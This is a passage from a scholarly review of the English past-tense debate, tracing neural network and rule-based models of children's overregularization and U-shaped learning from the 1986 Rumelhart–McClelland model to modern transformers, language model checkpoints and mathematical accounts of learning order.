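Pinker and Prince's most important objection here concerns the training schedule. Accuracy begins to fall exactly when the 410 new verbs are added, so the change in the network's behaviour follows a change in its training data. They argued that with other changes to the mix of verbs, the same network could produce almost any curve, including one that runs the opposite way. Rumelhart and McClelland had anticipated part of this objection. They granted that children hear all kinds of verbs from the beginning, but assumed that a child can learn a verb's past tense only after mastering its present tense. A spurt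 in vocabulary would then have the same effect as adding the new verbs.

Pinker and Prince checked this assumption against Roger Brown's notes on Adam, Eve and Sarah. About half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, with no jump before the errors began. The parents used mostly irregular verbs, whereas the simulation's second phase presented every verb equally often. Larger counts of children's speech in the 1990s also found no such jump. The objection holds, so the dip in the 1986 simulation does not explain why children get worse.

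They made the same point with plurals. Only four of the 25 most common nouns for countable objects have irregular plurals, so no child goes through a stage dominated by words like "feet". Yet Adam said "feet" nine times before he first said "foots", and Sarah said it 18 times. But nine correct uses could easily be luck, as could the short runs of correct verbs.

Pinker and Prince also wondered whether training the network on the first ten verbs for 190 early cycles instead of ten would have fixed the irregular ones so firmly that no dip followed. Extra practice would make no difference in the two-weight model above, because that model had already learned its first verbs perfectly and still lost them. It might have protected the 1986 network better, because that network's noisy units never quite stop making errors, so its weights would have kept growing. Rumelhart and McClelland's published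 run does not show whether the extra cycles would have prevented the dip.

Other objections concerned how the network coded words. Oykangand, an Australian language, has the words "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight), which break up into the same set of sound triples, so their codes are identical. "Slit" and "silt", which sound alike to people, have no triple in common. "Ring" and "wring" sound identical but have the past tenses "rang" and "wrung", and a network that receives only sound has to treat them as one verb. Pinker and Prince also pointed out that the network could learn to reverse every word as easily as it could learn to repeat it, although no human language has such a rule.

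These criticisms are correct, and the triples fail as a theory of how people represent words. But most of the criticisms apply to the way the model encoded words, not to networks in general. Later modellers replaced the triples with slots for each position in a word, and a network that also received a verb's meaning could separate "ring" from "wring". The backwards rule is harder to dismiss because it shows how little the design limits what a learner might acquire, but it has no bearing on the dip.

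Pinker and Prince put the network's failure rate on new verbs at 33%, or 28% counting only answers unlike anything a person would say. They reached 33% by adding the six verbs that got no response to the 18 that got at least one wrong response, and wrote that the network had not produced a single correct choice for those 18. But Rumelhart and McClelland's list shows a correct form above the threshold for 12 of the 18. That leaves six verbs with only wrong responses and six with no response, so a fairer figure for outright failure is 12 of 72, or 17%.

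That is still poor for a learner that had practised 336 regular verbs about 190 times each. Rumelhart and McClelland compared it with Berko's children, who gave the regular past tense for only 51% of invented verbs. Pinker and Prince replied that children outgrow this difficulty, and that any adult can give the past tense of "soak". They attributed the failure to the network's having no representation of "any verb stem". It has only responses to particular sounds, so it may produce no clear answer for a verb with an unfamiliar combination of sounds, while a rule would add -ed however the verb sounded. Their explanation is plausible, but a single network with one layer of weights and a poor scheme for encoding words cannot confirm it. Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell later reopened the question with a far more capable network.

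### A rule learner that also says "speaked"

Pinker and Prince also sketched a learner that uses explicit rules, to find out which of the network's successes depended on its being a network. They showed that this learner could overregularize too. This point has had less attention than the "membled" example.

Pinker and Prince's learner compares each stem with its past tense and records a candidate rule. "Speak, spoke" gives a rule that changes the vowel between p and k, with a strength of 1. "Tip, tipped" gives "add t after p", and "walk, walked" gives "add t after k". Both add t, so the learner merges them into a broader rule with a strength of 2. "Pace, paced" broadens that rule again and raises its strength to 3. To produce a past tense, the learner scores each candidate rule that fits the verb by multiplying the rule's strength by how closely the verb fits it, then uses the rule with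 the highest score. With their illustrative numbers, "spoke" at first scores 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and "speaked" scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the learner produces "spoke". Once the regular rule reaches a strength of 4, "speaked" scores 0.8 and the learner produces that instead.

A learner with many rules can get worse at "speak" for nearly the same reason as a network with none. In both, patterns compete, and each gains strength with every new verb that follows it. Pinker and Prince did not think that children work this way. They thought it more likely that young children know "go" and "went" as separate words and have not yet realized that one is the past tense of the other. Until they do, they have no pairs to learn a pattern from. But their sketch shows that neither side can treat the dip itself as evidence for a mechanism.

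Replying to questions from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in 1988, Pinker and Prince wrote that they had never claimed networks were incapable "in principle" of learning the past tense. They were asking only which theory was true of people. In their 1988 letter, Prince and Pinker also wrote that their opponents could either study a particular kind of network, with definite limits and predictions, or appeal to networks so general that they can compute anything. In the second case, they argued, the explanation would come from whatever rules the network happened to implement.

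### Hidden layers and growing vocabularies

Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman pursued the more promising of those options. They still used a single network but changed the parts that critics had attacked, starting with the single layer of weights.

Such a layer adds up the evidence from each input separately, so it cannot learn that two features together mean something different from either one alone. A standard example is a task whose answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. In Plunkett's *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition* (1991), a network solves it with two hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. A procedure called back-propagation trains hidden units by working out how much each contributed to the output error and adjusting its weights by gradient descent.

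Plunkett and Marchman, in *U-shaped learning and frequency effects in a multi-layered perceptron* (1991), compared networks with and without a hidden layer. They used artificial verbs of four kinds, modelled on "go, went" (an unrelated form), "hit, hit" (no change), "sing, sang" (a new vowel) and "walk, walked" (a suffix). They concluded that a network without hidden units was unlikely to learn any English-like mixture of these. They also varied the number of verbs of each kind and how often each verb appeared. Both affected which errors the networks made, and only some mixtures produced rule-like behaviour or U-shaped curves. When the sound of a stem gave a clue to its kind, as it often does in English, the networks did better overall but still overregularized.

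The list of verbs in this work did not change suddenly, and accuracy dipped for individual verbs at different times. This is closer to the recordings of children than the 1986 curve, in which accuracy fell for all eight irregular verbs at once. Why a dip can occur while the training data stay the same is a mathematical question.

In *From rote learning to system building* (1993), Plunkett and Marchman trained a network on a small set of verbs and gradually added more, testing it at successive points on both trained and new verbs. At first the network learned each verb separately and generalized little to new ones. Later it inflected new verbs systematically and began to make errors on irregular verbs. The timing of the change depended on how many regular and irregular verbs it had been trained on.

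This result became known as the critical mass hypothesis: small additions to the vocabulary make little difference until it reaches a certain size, and then the learner starts to treat verbs in a new way. The two-weight model has a simple version of this. An invented verb has no weight of its own, so its output is just the shared weight. After the model has fully learned R regular and I irregular verbs, that weight is

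s = (R − I) / (R + I + 1).

When the model knows four irregular verbs, it treats an invented verb as irregular if it also knows three regular verbs, is undecided if it knows four, and regularizes if it knows five or more. The formula's output changes smoothly, but scoring answers only as regular or irregular would make the change look abrupt.

Marchman and Bates, in *Continuity in lexical and morphological development* (1994), tested the hypothesis in children and reported that overregularization was related non-linearly to the number of verbs a child knew, as the network had suggested. This supports the idea that vocabulary matters, but it cannot show which camp is right, because a child who has to collect enough regular verbs before forming a rule would also begin to overregularize after learning a certain number of them.

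### Marcus against the gradual model

Plunkett and Marchman found that their 1993 network's curve resembled Adam's. Marcus, in *The acquisition of the English past tense in children and multilayered connectionist networks* (1995), argued that the resemblance was exaggerated, partly by unexplained changes in how they plotted their graphs. He listed three differences. The network's U-shaped curve came only after an abrupt change in the training regimen, while children's does not depend on such a change in what they hear. Children overregularize verbs like "sing" more than verbs like "hit", and they say things like "singed" more often than they give a regular verb an irregular past tense. The network did the reverse in both cases.

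The 1986 network did better on the last two points, despite its single layer and discredited encoding. This suggests that a more powerful network is not automatically a better model of a child.

Plunkett and Marchman defended their model in a reply the following year. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as abrupt, which the two-weight model again helps to clarify. If the 20 regular verbs arrive one at a time, and the model learns each one fully before the next is added, the first moves the output for the irregular verbs only from −1 to about −0.84, and each later one disturbs it less. The model never regularizes an irregular verb, yet the shared weight ends up at the same value as before, and the model regularizes invented verbs just as strongly.

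A gradually growing vocabulary can therefore give a learner a critical mass without causing a dip. Writers on both sides tended to treat the two together, but they need separate evidence. In this very simple learner, Marcus is right that the dip requires a sudden change in training. He was more careful about networks in general, and wrote that it was unknown whether any could match a child without unrealistic changes in training.

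In *Emergent Modularity and U-Shaped Learning in a Constructivist Neural Network*, Westermann (1998) trained a network on 8,000 examples of 1,066 verbs. Every round of training included the whole set, yet accuracy on many of the irregular verbs still dipped. The network itself grew during training. It began with two hidden units, each of which responded to about half of all possible verbs, so the same unit could handle "hear" and "fear" even though their past tenses are "heard" and "feared". Whenever learning stalled, the procedure added a unit in the region with the most errors. By the end there were 397 hidden units, and irregular verbs used more than twice as many units per verb as regular ones.

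Westermann's network had an easier task than the earlier ones because it only had to assign each verb to one of 23 ways of forming the past tense, not produce any sounds. It also had direct links from input to output alongside the growing hidden layer, and damaging the links affected regular and irregular verbs differently from damaging the hidden layer. One could fairly describe it as a network that had developed two routes. It still showed that a dip can occur without a change in the list of verbs.

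### A symbolic competitor

Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach, who had built a larger network in 1991, complained that critics kept attacking network models without offering a working alternative. Charles Ling responded with one in *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* (1994). He used decision trees, which sort examples by applying a series of tests. Each tree predicts one sound of the past tense from the sounds of the stem. The trees can be translated directly into if-then rules, whereas the knowledge in a network is spread over thousands of weights.

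Ling reports that the trees beat the networks "by a wide margin" on verbs absent from training. Such a test was needed because MacWhinney and Leinbach had tested their network on only 13 new verbs, all irregular, and it got nine wrong. MacWhinney later retrained the network and argued that it should do about as well as the trees, since both learned from the same data and the data contained a limited number of patterns. Ling replied that learners given the same data can still prefer different patterns, and that networks were worse at a simple part of the task, copying the stem unchanged into the past tense.

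To form "created", a learner has to reproduce "create" before adding the ending. If no verb in training began with c, a standard decision tree outputs the most common first letter instead, so it gets the word wrong. Ling changed this default so that the tree copies the input unchanged. MacWhinney and Leinbach had given their network links that copied the input straight to the output. Both sides of the debate had therefore built in some of the knowledge that Pinker and Prince said a rule would supply, that the stem stays the same whatever it is. Ling's result is good evidence that this kind of built-in help improves generalization, but weaker evidence about whether the mind uses symbols.

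We also learn little from the trees about the U-shaped curve. In an earlier version of the system, Westermann recounts, a dip appeared because the experimenters changed, during learning, the number of times a verb had to occur before the system memorized it as an exception. Any verb below that threshold was overregularized. Changing the threshold by hand is no more natural than changing the list of verbs. MacWhinney and Leinbach's network did not unlearn any irregular forms. By the mid-1990s, some networks had shown a dip and others had not, and a symbolic learner had shown one that depended on the threshold.

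### The exchange of 2002

In 2002 the two camps set out their positions side by side, with McClelland and Patterson defending the single network and Pinker and Michael Ullman the dual route. By then, simulations had established that a learner without explicit rules can overregularize and recover. Marcus, who favored the dual route, had already conceded this. McClelland and Patterson were no longer defending the details of the 1986 model, and later networks also used information about verb meanings.

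Researchers still disagreed about whether regular verbs need a rule. Defenders of the dual route could object that when a network adds -ed to an unfamiliar-sounding verb, it may do so because its designers built in a copying mechanism or some other piece of a rule. The U-shaped curve played little part in this dispute, since McClelland and Patterson's comparison focused on suddenness, uniformity and the effects of brain damage.

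Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), who favored the network approach, looked back on the debate and thought it unclear who had won. They credited the 1986 chapter with prompting a great deal of research on English, other languages, and what networks can do in general.

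## Modern networks tested on verbs and plurals

In the 2010s, engineers built networks that could inflect words in dozens of languages with few errors. They wanted to improve language software, and most weren't trying to explain how children learn language. But their networks were much more capable than those of the 1990s, so researchers soon tested them on the past tense.

Some of these tests use networks that, like the 1986 model, take in a stem and produce an inflected form. Others use language models, which learn only to predict text and come across "went" and "walked" in ordinary sentences, as children do.

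### A network that learned almost every verb

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, used an encoder-decoder, a design from machine translation. The encoder reads the stem one sound at a time. The decoder then produces the past tense one sound at a time, giving more weight to the relevant parts of the stem at each step. Because the network processes sounds in order, it can distinguish "slit" from "silt" while representing both words with the same set of sounds. The sound triples in the 1986 model could not do both.

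The dataset contained 4,039 English verbs, of which 168 were irregular. The network trained on 80% of the verbs, and the rest were split equally between development and testing. Each training verb appeared once in every pass through the data, so "go" was no more frequent than "sling". Training lasted 100 passes.

| Type of verb | Correct on training verbs | Correct on held-out test verbs |
|---|---|---|
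| Regular | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Irregular | 97.6% | 28.6% |

The network's 28.6% accuracy on new irregular verbs is not a concern. Someone who has never heard "threw" should say "throwed", and all the network's errors on these verbs were regular forms like this. The forms it got right were mostly ones it could infer from similar verbs, such as "withdrew" from "drew" and "slung" from "flung" and "clung".

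For comparison, Kirov and Cotterell ran a program by the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes that learns explicit rules. It got every new regular verb right but never ranked an irregular form first, even for irregular verbs in its training data.

Kirov and Cotterell argue that most of the objections from 1988 no longer apply. Their network can represent a word of any length, gives its own answers instead of choosing from a list, and makes no blends such as "ated". They also trained one network on four verb forms at once, with a tag marking the desired form. It learned the past tense faster than a network trained on the past tense alone. This result addresses the objection that a network could not share sound patterns between endings.

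They compare their network's accuracy with Pinker and Prince's figure of 67% for the 1986 model. A fairer count of that model's answers gives 83%, but the improvement is large either way.

Some objections still apply to the new network. It receives only sounds, so it cannot distinguish "write" from "right", although an extra tag could fix this. It could probably also learn to reverse every word. Kirov and Cotterell could not determine whether it had developed one route or two, because they had no way to see what it was computing.

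The training data stayed the same throughout, so the old complaint about a rigged training schedule does not apply. Accuracy on the irregular verbs as a group showed no clear dip, but the network alternated between correct and incorrect forms of some verbs. Its past tense of "cling" was "clinged" at pass 5, "clung" at 11, "cling" at 13, "clinged" at 14, "clung" at 18 and "clinged" at 21, before it settled on "clung". Kirov and Cotterell call this a "micro" U-shape, a term from Plunkett and Marchman, and add that not every irregular verb showed it.

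Kirov and Cotterell list the changing outputs for four verbs, and in each case the first form listed is an error. The early period of correct answers, the left arm of the U, is missing. This may be partly because they weighted all verbs equally in training. Children probably learn "went" early because they hear it constantly, but in this training "go" appeared no more often than other verbs. Kirov and Cotterell had good reasons for the equal weighting, since people seem to generalize from the number of different words that follow a pattern.

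### The same network, trained again

Kirov and Cotterell also compared their network with adults. Albright and Hayes had asked people for the past tense of invented verbs such as "rife" and counted how many said "rifed" and how many "rofe". The rank correlation between the network's probabilities and the human answers was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. The rule-learning program's correlations were 0.35 and 0.36.

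Those figures came from one trained network. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same design 20 times with different random starting weights. Every copy learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but on invented verbs the correlations with people's responses ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones.

Perhaps each network should count as one person, since people differ too. Corkery and colleagues tried this by pooling the answers of 50 networks. Their correlation with people's answers was 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. The pooled networks also preferred an irregular form for four of the invented verbs, whereas people did so only for "chind", which they left unchanged.

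The networks matched people better on invented verbs after ten passes through the training data than after 100, but at ten passes they had learned only 6.5% of the real irregular verbs. Adults handle both kinds of verb, so neither stage is a good model of an adult.

Both studies used recurrent networks, which read a word step by step and carry information forward. Most researchers have since moved to transformers, the design behind today's language models. In *How do we get there?*, Ma and Gao (2022) trained transformers on nearly the same verbs. When they kept the original mix of verbs, the networks got at least 93% of new regular verbs right, but their answers for invented verbs still matched people's only weakly.

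Ma and Gao also varied the mix of regular and irregular verbs, which bears on the dispute about what children hear. In one version, each training pass contained 129 irregular verbs and 48 regular ones, close to the proportions in parents' speech. The basic transformer then got only 59% of new regular verbs right. In another version, common irregular forms like "went" appeared so often that irregular verbs made up 92% of the examples, but every regular verb in the training set still appeared once. That network got 96% right. The first network was trained on far fewer regular examples in total, so the mix may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that a few very frequent exceptions need not stop a network from learning -ed if it is trained on enough different regular verbs.

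### Why German is a better test than English

In English, the regular ending is also by far the most common. A learner that applies a rule and a learner that copies the most common pattern would both produce "ricked" as the past tense of an unfamiliar verb "rick", so that answer doesn't show which kind of learner produced it.

German plurals can help distinguish a learner that follows frequency from one that has a default rule. German nouns form the plural in several ways. For example, "Lampe" (lamp) becomes "Lampen", "Tanz" (dance) becomes "Tänze", and "Auto" becomes "Autos". *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023) points out that no pattern covers a majority of nouns. The most frequent ending is -en, and -s is the rarest. Yet Marcus and several co-authors argued in 1995 that -s is the default, the ending German speakers use when no other ending fits. If they are right, a learner that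 follows frequency should add -en or -e to an unfamiliar noun, while a learner with a default rule should add -s.

Kate McCurdy, Sharon Goldwater and Adam Lopez gave encoder-decoders this test in 2020. The networks put -e on about 80% of invented nouns, while people did so for 45%, according to *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026). The networks used one common ending far too often, but the human figure is also a problem for the dual-route account. People who choose -e nearly half the time are not automatically adding -s to every new noun, so -s can be the default only as a last resort, for nouns that resemble no familiar ones.

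A correct -s would not prove much by itself either. According to the same summary, Verna Dankers and colleagues found in 2021 that a network trained on German plurals used word length to predict -s, which may work for many nouns but is not a rule of German.

Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues compared transformers with Spanish speakers on a verb pattern that has no obvious reason behind it. The verb "salir" (to leave) has an irregular stem in "salgo" (I leave), and the same stem appears throughout the present subjunctive, as in "salga". About 7% of Spanish verbs have this pattern. In an earlier experiment, 107 Spanish speakers saw two forms of an invented verb, with different stems, and supplied a third. They used the irregular stem in 33% of their answers, while transformers used it in 43% to 49%, even when only a tenth of their training verbs had the pattern. *Character-aware Transformers Learn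 an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) reports the same kind of mismatch for transformers that work letter by letter.

The networks in the English and Spanish studies were too willing to extend irregular patterns to new verbs, which children seldom do.

### Training on a child's vocabulary

Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Evaluating the Evaluation of Neural Morphological Inflection Models*, blame inconsistent training and evaluation methods for much of the confusion over whether these networks resemble children. Because a four-year-old has not learned from a set of 4,000 verbs, all encountered equally often, they sought more realistic training data. They took English and German words from speech addressed to children in the CHILDES recordings. For Arabic, they took word frequencies from an annotated collection of texts because the Arabic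 recordings lacked suitable labels.

The training sets started at 100 words and grew by 100 at a time, to no more than 1,000. More frequent words were more likely to be chosen, so the smallest sets held mostly common words. The study drew five samples for each language because children develop in similar ways despite hearing different words. It tested a transformer, two versions of a network that edits the stem letter by letter, and a simpler program that was not a network.

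Realistic sampling made the task harder. With 100 English words, average accuracy was 59% when common words came first and 66% when every word had an equal chance of being chosen. Accuracy also varied by five or six percentage points between samples.

Kodner and colleagues then sorted the errors by hand and compared them with children's.

| Language | What children do | What the best network did |
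|---|---|---|
| English | Add -ed to irregular verbs, and very rarely the reverse | Errors rose briefly at 300 words, because it gave verbs irregular forms they should not have |
| Arabic | Use the feminine plural ending too widely for a time, then recover | Improved steadily, mostly making errors that are very rare in children |
| German | Learn -e early and overuse -s for a time | Overused -e from 200 words on, and -s at around 300 to 400 |

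The spike in English errors doesn't match the decline seen in children, who start saying "goed" for "went", whereas the network was producing forms like "twet" for "tweeted". The spike may also be due to chance. Kodner and colleagues sorted the errors for only one of the five samples, and English errors of all kinds made up less than a tenth of the answers, so a slightly unlucky choice of words could produce a spike.

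Children learning Arabic plurals show two U-shaped curves to look for in a network. Some nouns take an ending, usually -ūn for masculine nouns and -āt for feminine ones. Others change internally, a little like "foot" and "feet", in any of about 30 ways. Dorit Ravid and Rola Farah reported in 1999 that Palestinian children first keep the two endings apart, then put the feminine one on masculine nouns, and later recover. The children also, for a time, put the feminine ending on nouns that should change internally. The network showed neither pattern. Most of its errors were wrong internal changes. It also used the feminine ending in place of the masculine 32 times and the masculine in place of the feminine 20 times, though children hardly ever make the second error.

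German was the most encouraging case. The plural endings appeared in roughly the order that children learn them. For a while, the network also put -s on nouns that do not take it, even though -s is the rarest ending. But it still made too many errors overall.

This study is a flawed test of the U-shaped curve because all the test words were new to the network, at every vocabulary size. A child's curve concerns words the child already had right, and "throwed" is a sensible answer for anyone who has never heard "threw". The English results therefore show what errors the networks make on unfamiliar verbs, but they could not have shown a network getting "went" right, then wrong, then right again. The Arabic result is harder to dismiss, because a child who has learned which ending goes with which gender can apply it to new nouns, so a temporary confusion should show up on new nouns too.

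Kodner and colleagues also object that Kirov and Cotterell's "micro" U-shape is really oscillation, "something never reported in the developmental literature". The sequence "clinged, clung, cling, clinged, clung" is indeed not a U, but children do waver, as Abe did for months between "ate" and "eated". The network may also look more erratic than it is, because Kirov and Cotterell list only its most probable answer. If the probability of "clung" drifts from 51% to 49%, the listed answer flips, though the network has barely changed. Recording the probabilities would show whether the network was wavering as children do or swinging between extremes.

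The journal version, *Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition models* (Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025), also maintains that the networks often perform well, but that it remains uncertain whether they are suitable models of children.

### What success on new verbs shows

A network that adds -ed correctly to new verbs has generalized, as Berko's children did, and by 2018 it was clear that networks could do this for English. But success on new verbs does not show what mechanism a network uses, as the network that relied on word length demonstrates, or how the network learned it.

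Two learners can reach the same ability by different paths. The two-weight model had a dip when the regular verbs were introduced all at once and none when they were introduced one at a time. In both cases it ended up treating new verbs the same way, so testing only the finished model could not have distinguished the two training histories. The 1986 network had a dip and handled new verbs poorly, while Kirov and Cotterell's network had no overall dip and handled them excellently.

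So the curve needs its own test. It matters if a network is proposed as a model of how children learn, but not if the question is only whether a network can learn the past tense without being given a rule. Tests of finished language models cannot show whether learning followed a U-shaped curve. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), for example, compares people and language models on the plurals of 30 invented words in each of four languages, but only after training has ended.

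Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Some Innate Characteristics of Neural Models of Morphological Inflection*, find that modern inflection networks still lack children's temporary setbacks and their preference for regular errors. Their suggestion that these failings are "innate" to this class of network seems too strong, because networks trained by gradient descent can regress. Westermann's 1998 network lost and regained irregular verbs while its list of verbs stayed the same. In Sabatelli's wave-tracing task, a network also got worse at exceptions it had partly learned, and the effect was much stronger when the exceptions were rare. It is still unclear why networks built for inflection so seldom regress in the way children do.

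### Models that learn from sentences

Children aren't given lists of verb stems and past tenses, so Haga, Sugawara and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Overregularization in Children with Small Language Models*, trained language models on about five million words of speech to children. Their main model was a small version of GPT with 11 million parameters (adjustable weights), which processed text one letter at a time. They also tested a larger version and a model with a different design, BabyBERTa, and tried training on Wikipedia.

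A language model has no dedicated output for the past tense of "write", so researchers tested it with minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one form. The model assigns a probability to "John wrote this article" and to "John writed this article", and the more probable sentence counts as its choice. The researchers made 1,000 sets of these sentences and scored a verb only once its base form and its past tense had both appeared in the training text. This is closer to the question about children than a test on new verbs, because it measures whether the model gets worse at verbs it has already been trained on.

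Most of the curves for the letter-by-letter GPT models, averaged over all verbs, looked U-shaped during the first 4,000 training steps. But in most cases they began at 50% correct or lower, no better than guessing, and ended not much higher. Children are nearly always right at both ends of the U. BabyBERTa did worse than the GPT models, and picked the wrong form more than 80% of the time for most of its training.

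Haga and colleagues then grouped the verbs into eight classes by how their sound changes. The class containing "bring", "have", "buy", "make", "catch" and "teach" came closest to the child's sequence. The small GPT model preferred the correct forms at around 1,000 to 2,000 steps, the regularized forms at 2,000 to 4,000, and increasingly the correct forms after that. Before step 1,000 it had also preferred the regularized forms, a phase not seen in children.

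The other classes did not follow this sequence. The model was mostly right throughout on verbs that don't change in the past tense, such as "hurt" and "shut", which matches what children do. For "build", "bend" and "spend", it still preferred the wrong form about 90% of the time late in training.

This is the best evidence so far of a child-like curve in a language model, but it is fragile. The curves were generally unstable, and there is a fair chance that at least one of eight unstable curves would have the right shape. Within the successful class, "have" and "make" showed the clearest curves, and a few verbs in other classes, including "come" and "break", also showed one. The past tenses of these verbs are spelled much like their present forms. "Make" and "made", for example, differ by one letter, which should help a model that takes letters as input but not a child who cannot read.

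The GPT models also preferred "writed" to "wroted" throughout training, without the later shift towards forms like "wroted" that Kuczaj reported in children.

Haga and colleagues suspect that the model or its training data was too small. They also suspect that the test sentences may have been partly at fault, since many had no word like "yesterday" to show that the past tense was needed. Small models also seem unstable on other errors that children make. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) tests models trained on CHILDES for errors such as "she fell the cup", where an adult would say "she made the cup fall". The models' tendency to accept such sentences went up and down during training, and the paper leaves a systematic study of the curves to future work.

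### Larger models, and how a dip could go missing

Developers have published checkpoints for several larger models. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested two families of these models in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*. They used Pythia models, which were built for research on training, with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI.

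The test used 32 pairs of endings for short openings. After "I love", for example, a model should assign a higher probability to "books." than to "book.". Averaged over all the pairs, Pythia's preference for the right form was flat at first, began to rise before the model had been trained on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and levelled off somewhere between one billion and ten billion. By then the right forms were about 30 to 35 times as probable as the wrong ones. OLMo 3 seemed to follow the same course, but its developers had not released checkpoints early enough to show the initial flat stretch.

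The curve has a plateau, a rise and another plateau, so it is not U-shaped. But these pairs could not have revealed overregularization, because none of them compares an irregular form with a regularized one. After "Most cats eat most", the choice is between "mice" and "mouse", and after "The book is", it is between "written" and "wrote". A model could give "mouses" a higher probability than "mice" for a long period of training and still score perfectly on these pairs.

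Shirin Abkenar and colleagues use the term "U-shaped" for a pattern across model sizes. Two mid-sized Pythia models correctly ranked "Smiles indicate happiness" above "Smiles indicate happy", the model with 6.9 billion parameters did not, and the one with 12 billion did. This compares four fully trained models on one sentence, so it does not show any model losing something it had learned.

Even with better pairs, an average could hide the dip. Suppose a test covers 20 irregular verbs, and accuracy on each falls from 100% to 40% for a tenth of the training, but at different times, so that only two verbs are at 40% at any moment. The average then stays at 94%, even though every verb follows a U-shaped curve. Including regular forms in the average makes the dip even harder to see, because they improve while the exceptions decline.

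*When Irregularity Helps* (Zhang, 2026) tested two transformers on the Japanese past tense, and both got about 98% right. One made only eight errors, but two of them were on an irregular group that contains just 0.9% of the verbs. Eight errors are too few to say much about Japanese, but they show that even after training, a score of 98% reveals little about how a model handles rare exceptions.

The other difficulty is the gaps between checkpoints. Pythia was trained on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so the range from one billion to ten billion tokens, where the rise ended, runs from about step 480 to step 4,800. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tested three checkpoints in that range, at steps 512, 1,000 and 3,000. Their next checkpoint was at step 13,000, so they could have missed a dip that lasted 5,000 steps. The model that learned and then lost the pronoun rule did so in under 3,000 steps.

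Two other studies sample early training more closely. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tests a model on 1,000 minimal pairs for each of many grammatical patterns, with checkpoints at steps 100, 350 and 1,250 and wider gaps later. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) has a checkpoint every 100 steps and includes irregular past participles such as "written". Accuracy on these participles in held-out sentences passed successive thresholds at steps 500, 600, 800 and 1,400. These are only the steps at which the model first reached each threshold, so they would not show a later fall in accuracy.

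A fair test would compare "went" with "goed" and "came" with "comed", plot each verb separately, use closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this over several training runs. Haga and colleagues did most of this on a model about a thousand times smaller than the largest Pythia. Pythia's 154 public checkpoints already provide much of the material for doing it on larger models, and Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used 27 of them.

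## Mathematical accounts of stages, dips and thresholds

Westermann's simulation showed that a dip can occur with a fixed list of verbs, but explaining why requires a much simpler learner whose equations can be solved. Mathematics also bears on another question from the dispute about children, which is how many exceptions a pattern can have before a learner stops extending it to new words.

### Why strong patterns come first

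In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) solved the equations for a network that learns facts such as "a canary can fly". The network has an input unit for each item, a hidden layer, and an output unit for each property. Every unit passes on the weighted sum of its inputs, which makes this a deep linear network. Multiplying by two sets of weights in turn has the same effect as multiplying by one suitable set, so the hidden layer adds no computing power, but it does change the course of learning.

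The solution depends on simplifying assumptions. The weights start near zero, and each learning step is so small that the network processes many examples before its weights change noticeably. The items are equally common and share no input units, so nothing in the input makes a canary more like a salmon than like an oak.

Saxe and colleagues use singular value decomposition to break the training data into separate patterns. Each pattern links a group of items to properties they tend to share, such as animals to movement. Its strength, s, reflects how much of the training data it accounts for. Broad distinctions, such as between animals and plants, are usually stronger than fine ones, such as between birds and fish.

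Because of the hidden layer, each pattern has to pass through two weights in a row, and the amount the network has learned of it, a, is their product. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, so while both are tiny, neither moves much. If the two are equal, a grows at the rate 2a(s − a)/τ, where τ is a time constant that gets longer as the learning steps get smaller. Growth is slow at first because a is small, then speeds up, then slows again as a approaches s. Starting from a value a0, this gives

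a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a0).

A pattern of strength s reaches half its strength at t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a0 − 1). With a0 = 0.01, that is about 0.75τ for a pattern of strength 4 and 2.30τ for a pattern of strength 1. Without the hidden layer, both would reach half strength at about 0.69τ. The hidden layer therefore makes the network learn its patterns one after another, starting with the strongest.

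Whether the learning looks sudden depends on the starting weights. In the example above, the weaker pattern takes about 1.2τ to reach 10% of its strength and another 2.2τ to reach 90%, so the rise looks gradual. If a0 is one millionth instead, reaching 10% takes 5.8τ, but the climb from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2τ. The smaller the initial weights, the more the curve looks like a long plateau followed by a stage-like change.

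Simulations of the same linear network matched the formula closely. It is less clear how far the theory applies to nonlinear networks, which include nearly all networks in practical use. Saxe and colleagues point to an earlier nonlinear network that learned to separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. Their equations produce the same order for any data with this kind of branching structure, but they match the nonlinear network's learning only in general shape, not numerically.

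*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on an artificial language learned in a similar order, with a word class learned before its subclasses. In the training data, only words from one subclass followed a certain three-word opening. After 15,000 training steps, the transformer ranked some words from sibling subclasses above some of the correct ones, but it never ranked a word from another class above a correct one.

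### How a broad pattern causes an error

Saxe and colleagues used the theory to explain why children sometimes believe things nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. The network's output for any fact is the sum of contributions from each pattern, and these can have opposite signs. If a pattern that contributes to the wrong answer is stronger than the one that corrects it, the network learns the error first.

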